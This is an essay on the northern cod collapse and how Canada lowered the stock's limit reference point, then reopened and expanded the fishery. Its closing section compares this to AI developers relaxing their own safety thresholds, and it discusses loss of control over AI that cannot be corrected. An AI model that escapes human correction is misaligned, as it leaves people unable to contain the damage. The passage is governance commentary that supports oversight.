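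Predators can cause depensation in another way. If seals eat 10,000 tonnes of cod a year, they take 5 percent of a stock of 200,000 tonnes but half of a stock of 20,000. Some biologists think this has happened in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2019/021* (2019) estimates that 55 to 57 percent of the adult cod there die of natural causes each year, up from 18 percent in the 1970s, and projects that the stock will keep declining even without fishing. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* warns that deaths at such a rate could drive the stock to extinction. Of Canada's cod stocks, this one seems the most likely to have passed a point of no return.

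The evidence against seals is weaker for northern cod. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2019/050* (2019) did not find seals to be a significant cause of death. At the 2023 review, two new analyses suggested that seals may kill many young cod. But the apparent effect of seals rose and fell with the climate, and the scientists could not separate the two, so they left seals out of their model.

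Hunger is a better-supported explanation for the cod's natural mortality. Capelin, the cod's main food, collapsed in 1991, just before natural mortality peaked, and later rises in mortality also came when capelin were scarce. The department attributes most of the natural mortality since 2010 to the supply of capelin. In 2024 and 2025 capelin were near their highest level since the collapse, and the cod grew. Capelin cannot fully explain natural mortality, which has varied more widely than the capelin figures predict.

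People also never entirely stopped fishing, and small inshore fisheries continued in most years of the moratorium. The Narwhal reports that the department raised the northern cod quota from 4,000 tonnes in 2015 to 13,000 in 2017. The stock was still in the Critical Zone, where the department's own policy was to keep catches as low as possible. Memorial University's guide *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery* records that a leader of the fishers' union was calling for significant increases at the time.

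In 2019 the biologists George Rose and Carl Walters argued that much of the mortality counted as natural could be unreported catch. The department accepts that it cannot rule this out with its model, but for recent years the explanation would require a great deal of unreported fishing. For 2023 the model estimates a natural mortality of 0.31 and a fishing mortality of 0.03. If half of the natural deaths were unreported catch, fishing killed about six times as many cod as the model estimates.

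Small catches could still have slowed the recovery. Published estimates suggest that a small cod population grows by 9 to 19 percent a year, so a fishery that takes 4 percent of the stock each year removes between a fifth and almost half of that growth. Hunger and continued fishing therefore explain much of the delay, and neither explanation requires the stock to have fallen below a critical size.

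### A collapse point that depends on the sea

Sguotti and colleagues tested a further possibility, that the point of collapse itself moves with sea temperature. In their model, stock size Z settles where:

Z³ = βZ + α

Heavier fishing normally lowers α, and temperature changes β. When β is zero or less, each level of fishing leads to one stock size, so a stock that declines under heavy fishing recovers along the same path when fishing eases. When β is 3, two stable stock sizes are possible for any α between −2 and 2. A large stock collapses when fishing pushes α below −2 and does not recover until α rises above 2, so managers have to cut fishing far below the level that caused the collapse. If a temperature change lowers β to 1, the collapse and recovery thresholds move to about −0.4 and 0.4, and recovery becomes much easier.

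The model generally fitted the 19 stocks better than simpler models did, which is some evidence that cod thresholds move. It is less informative about the northern cod, for which the estimated effect of temperature is close to zero and the estimated effect of fishing has the wrong sign, with heavier fishing associated with more cod. This is probably because boats fished hard while cod were plentiful and very little after the collapse.

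### How the official limit fell

Fisheries and Oceans Canada first set a limit reference point for northern cod in 2010, at the average spawning stock of the 1980s. Its *Evaluation of the biomass limit reference point for Northern Cod* (2019) explains that the department chose this level because the stock had been smaller ever since the 1980s and had produced few young. The choice was cautious because the real danger point could have been anywhere between that average and the much smaller stock that followed. The scientists said they should reassess the limit when they had data from a larger stock.

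Canadian government scientists replaced the limit for northern cod in October 2023. Their old model used data from 1983 on, starting shortly before the collapse. The new one used data back to 1954 and added surveys of young cod and capelin. From the longer record, they estimated how many young a spawning stock of a given size produces, and then the biomass that would give the maximum sustainable yield. They set the new limit at 40 percent of that biomass, in line with national policy.

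The old model estimated the 2021 spawning stock at 411,000 tonnes, which was 52 percent of the old limit. The new model estimated it at 368,000 tonnes, which was 116 percent of the new limit. The stock therefore left the Critical Zone even though the estimate of its size had fallen by a tenth. The department acknowledged that the change came from lowering the limit and not from an increase in cod.

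Fisheries and Oceans Canada has been less clear about the size of the change. Its *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as roughly 40 percent higher than the new one. The percentages above imply an old limit of about 790,000 tonnes and a new one of about 317,000, which makes the old limit 150 percent higher. Rose gave a parliamentary committee similar figures of over 800,000 tonnes before the change and somewhat above 300,000 after it (openparliament.ca). Since 317,000 is 40 percent of 790,000, the department may have confused "40 percent of" with "40 percent higher".

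The limit has kept falling since then. The 2025 figures below come from an interview Paul Regular, who leads the department's assessment, gave to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website.

| Assessment | Spawning stock (thousand tonnes) | Stock as a multiple of the limit | Implied limit (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, for 2021 | 411 | 0.52 | 790 |
| New model, for 2021 | 368 | 1.16 | 317 |
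| 2025 | 524 | about 2 | about 262 |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | 238 |

From the first row to the last, the estimated stock rose by 32 percent and the limit fell by 70 percent. If the department had kept the limit at 317,000 tonnes, the stock in 2026 would be 1.7 times the limit and still in the Cautious Zone. Under the 2010 limit, the stock would be in the Critical Zone. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone".

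A limit of this kind can fall because conditions have got worse. In the logistic model, the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield is half the carrying capacity, so a limit set at 40 percent of that stock is a fifth of the carrying capacity. If food becomes scarce and the carrying capacity drops from 1,000 to 600 thousand tonnes, the limit drops from 200 to 120 thousand tonnes. A stock of 150 thousand tonnes then moves from the Critical Zone to the Cautious Zone even though it has not grown.

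There is a reasonable case for lowering the limit. Jake Rice, a former chief scientist at the department, told the same website that changes in the ocean had put the old rebuilding target out of reach. If so, keeping the old limit would have restricted fishing indefinitely for a recovery that could not happen. The case would be much weaker if the stock were unproductive because it was small, since a lower limit would then help to keep it small. The evidence on depensation and capelin favours Rice's explanation. But the ocean could change back, and if capelin and cod growth return to their old levels, the same reasoning would require the department to raise the limit again.

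### From reopening to "healthy"

The lower limit soon led to larger catches. The Government of Canada (2024) announced the end of the moratorium in June 2024, with a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes. FFAW-Unifor, the union that represents the province's inshore fishers, challenged the decision in court and obtained the advice officials had given on it. According to FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024), officials had recommended keeping the small existing fishery at 13,000 tonnes and warned that 18,000 might increase the risk of the stock falling back into the Critical Zone.

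Political advisers in the minister's office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory", as National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports. All six of the province's governing-party MPs were pushing for it, according to a CBC report that Saving Seafood (2024) republished. In their note, the officials also assured the minister that reopening would comply with fisheries law.

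The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. The Government of Canada's *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador* (2025) justified the increase by saying that the stock had been stable since 2017 and was larger than scientists had thought. Its *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025) adds that industry leaders wanted higher quotas to rebuild markets and expand processing. Noel Cadigan, who developed the fisheries department's earlier model, objected that the department's guidelines require it to reduce fishing progressively in the Cautious Zone (Pique Newsmagazine, *Scientists question Ottawa more than doubling cod catch in Newfoundland and Labrador*).

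In September 2025 the department set a lower boundary for the Healthy Zone for the first time, at twice the limit reference point. Its July 2026 report estimated the stock at 542,000 tonnes of spawners, 2.3 times the limit, with a 70 percent chance of being in the Healthy Zone. The quota had already risen again in June, to 59,000 tonnes. Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) puts the total harvest rate at 12 percent, far below the 36 percent or more that Harris's panel estimated for the late 1980s.

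The department projected what different yearly removals would do to the stock by 2029:

| Yearly removals (tonnes) | Chance that the stock shrinks | Chance of the Critical Zone | Chance of the Healthy Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 42,867 (authorised for 2025) | 36% | 3% | 68% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% | 60% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% | 53% |

Removals for 2026 should be close to the third row. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts them above 65,000 tonnes, counting foreign fleets and recreational fishing. So the department accepted a 5 percent chance that the stock would return to the Critical Zone within three years, and a much larger chance that it would stop growing.

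### Tags that did not come back

These estimates depend on a decision about tagging data. Scientists tag cod and count how many tags fishers return. If fishers catch 40 of 1,000 tagged cod in a year and return every tag, they are probably taking about 4 percent of the stock. If they then land twice as many fish, about twice as many tags should come back, unless the stock has also grown. Boats landed 28,245 tonnes of northern cod in 2025, more than twice the 2023 catch, but tag returns did not rise.

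There may be far more cod than the surveys suggest, or fishers may now return fewer of the tags they find, but the department does not know. After it left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards, each new year of data changed its estimates less.

Leaving out the tagging data does not seem to have inflated the stock estimate. The tags indicated lighter fishing, and therefore more cod, and the estimate for 2025 has since fallen from 524,000 tonnes to 449,000. Even so, leaving out data is an uncomfortable way to settle a conflict in the evidence. In the 1980s, the scientists took the midpoint between estimates based on their surveys and on the trawlers' catch rates. This time they dropped one of two conflicting sources, again without knowing what was wrong with it.

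### The argument over the word "healthy"

Environmental groups objected to only some of the changes. Oceans North, a conservation charity that took part in the 2023 review, first responded by supporting evidence-based management in *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023). It became more critical when the department set the line for "healthy". In *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025), it pointed out that this line was 270,000 tonnes below the old limit for "critical", and that scientists alone set the limit reference point while managers, whom industry can influence, set the upper line. In 2026 the group asked the department to hold total removals at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer (Oceans North 2026).

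Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) goes further and denies any meaningful increase in the amount of cod. This is too strong, because the department's current series rises from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, or 60 percent in two years. Oceana is right that the same amount of fish would have counted as critically depleted a few years ago.

The union FFAW-Unifor had lobbied for years to change the limit. In its *Turning the Tide* (2023), senior scientist Erin Carruthers argues that a stock this small cannot be badly impaired, because it recovered from a similar size in the late 1970s. This is a better argument than the appeal to policy, but Harris attributed that recovery mostly to luck, and capelin had not yet collapsed at the time.

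Rose replies that if the stock had been out of danger since 2016, at least one or two of those years should have produced an average number of young, and none did. The department now puts the number of young since 2015 at about 80 percent of the level before the collapse. By that estimate, the cod are not failing to breed. However, the department counts fish in their first year, and Rose doubts that such counts show how productive the stock will be for a fishery.

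FFAW-Unifor's *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026) also cites a fisher who reports landing over 60,000 pounds of cod in three days. Good catches are weak evidence of a healthy stock, since they misled scientists in the 1980s. The research surveys are more persuasive, although the 2025 survey was incomplete.

Fishers want different things. The union welcomed the lower limit but fought the reopening, partly because it let offshore trawlers back in. The industry executive Carey Bonnell told the Washington website that managers can change course each year if a survey result is poor. The minister had the same power in 1989 but barely used it.

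### The cod that have not recovered

The two stocks next to the northern cod have done much worse. Canada closed the 3Ps fishery off southern Newfoundland only from 1994 to 1996, and catches then rose quickly to 1980s levels. In March 2016 the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries for seafood buyers, declared the fishery sustainable, but it suspended the certificate fourteen months later.

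*New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the 3Ps stock was near its lowest level on record, with no sign of recovery. The main spawning stock figures for the year were unavailable. *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (Ardis, 2026) reports that the future of the commercial fishery was in question.

In the northern Gulf of St Lawrence, the spawning stock has been low for thirty years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2023/035* (2023) estimates it at 42,906 tonnes in 2022, or 60 percent of its limit. The department has ruled out commercial cod fishing there until at least 2029 and capped removals from all sources at 500 tonnes a year.

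The comparison does not establish that 3Ps failed because its closure was too short, since the northern Gulf cod also remain in trouble, and 3Ps has stronger signs of depensation and different waters. It does show that the department has not simply declared all its cod healthy, because the department lowered the limit for the stock with the best data and the longest closure but left the neighbouring stocks in the Critical Zone.

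### Moving a safety line for AI

An AI developer could revise a safety threshold much as the department revised its limit. If its models may have crossed its own warning threshold, as METR thought Anthropic's might have, the developer can slow down or decide that the threshold was too cautious. It may be right that the threshold was too cautious, since people often set crude thresholds when they know little, as the scientists did in 2010. But slowing down costs the developer money and moving the threshold does not, so outsiders have reason to ask for better evidence before accepting the change.

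The cod record does not prove that commercial pressure lowered the limit. The scientists had their own reasons for lowering it, and critics as well as industry attended their review. Pressure is easier to see in ministers' later decisions about how fast to raise the quota. An AI developer that sets its own thresholds decides both where the limit is and how fast to proceed.

The department published its stock estimates in tonnes, so outsiders could work out how far the limit had moved and what the stock's status would have been under the old one. A developer that relaxes a threshold could likewise keep reporting how its new models compare with the old threshold. It could also commit, before it knows whether its next model will pass, to the kinds of evidence that would justify a change.

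If the cod limit is now too low, surveys should show the stock shrinking within a few years, and the minister can cut the quota. An AI developer that has relaxed its threshold too far may get no warning, or may get one only after the system can no longer be corrected.

The closure lasted 32 years, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) includes the union president's recollection that the fish plant in her home town had about 1,000 workers before the moratorium and 200 when it reopened to process shrimp. But Newfoundlanders had other means of support. Unemployment insurance helped at first, and many people moved away or turned to other catches. Even in 2025, the province sold $708 million of snow crab and $62 million of northern cod.

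People also stayed in charge of the fishery. They kept surveying the cod, closed an inshore fishery in 2003 when they thought it was catching too many, and corrected their models. Much of the recovery then depended on capelin and ocean conditions, and they could only wait for these to improve. After a loss of control over AI in the strict sense, nobody could do this work or wait for a recovery.

The cod are a better guide to what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, in which people can still contain the damage, but with great difficulty. Containing it might take decades, and people would probably disagree about when they had finished. The southern Gulf cod are a warning that people might also fail, even while they still have the means to act.
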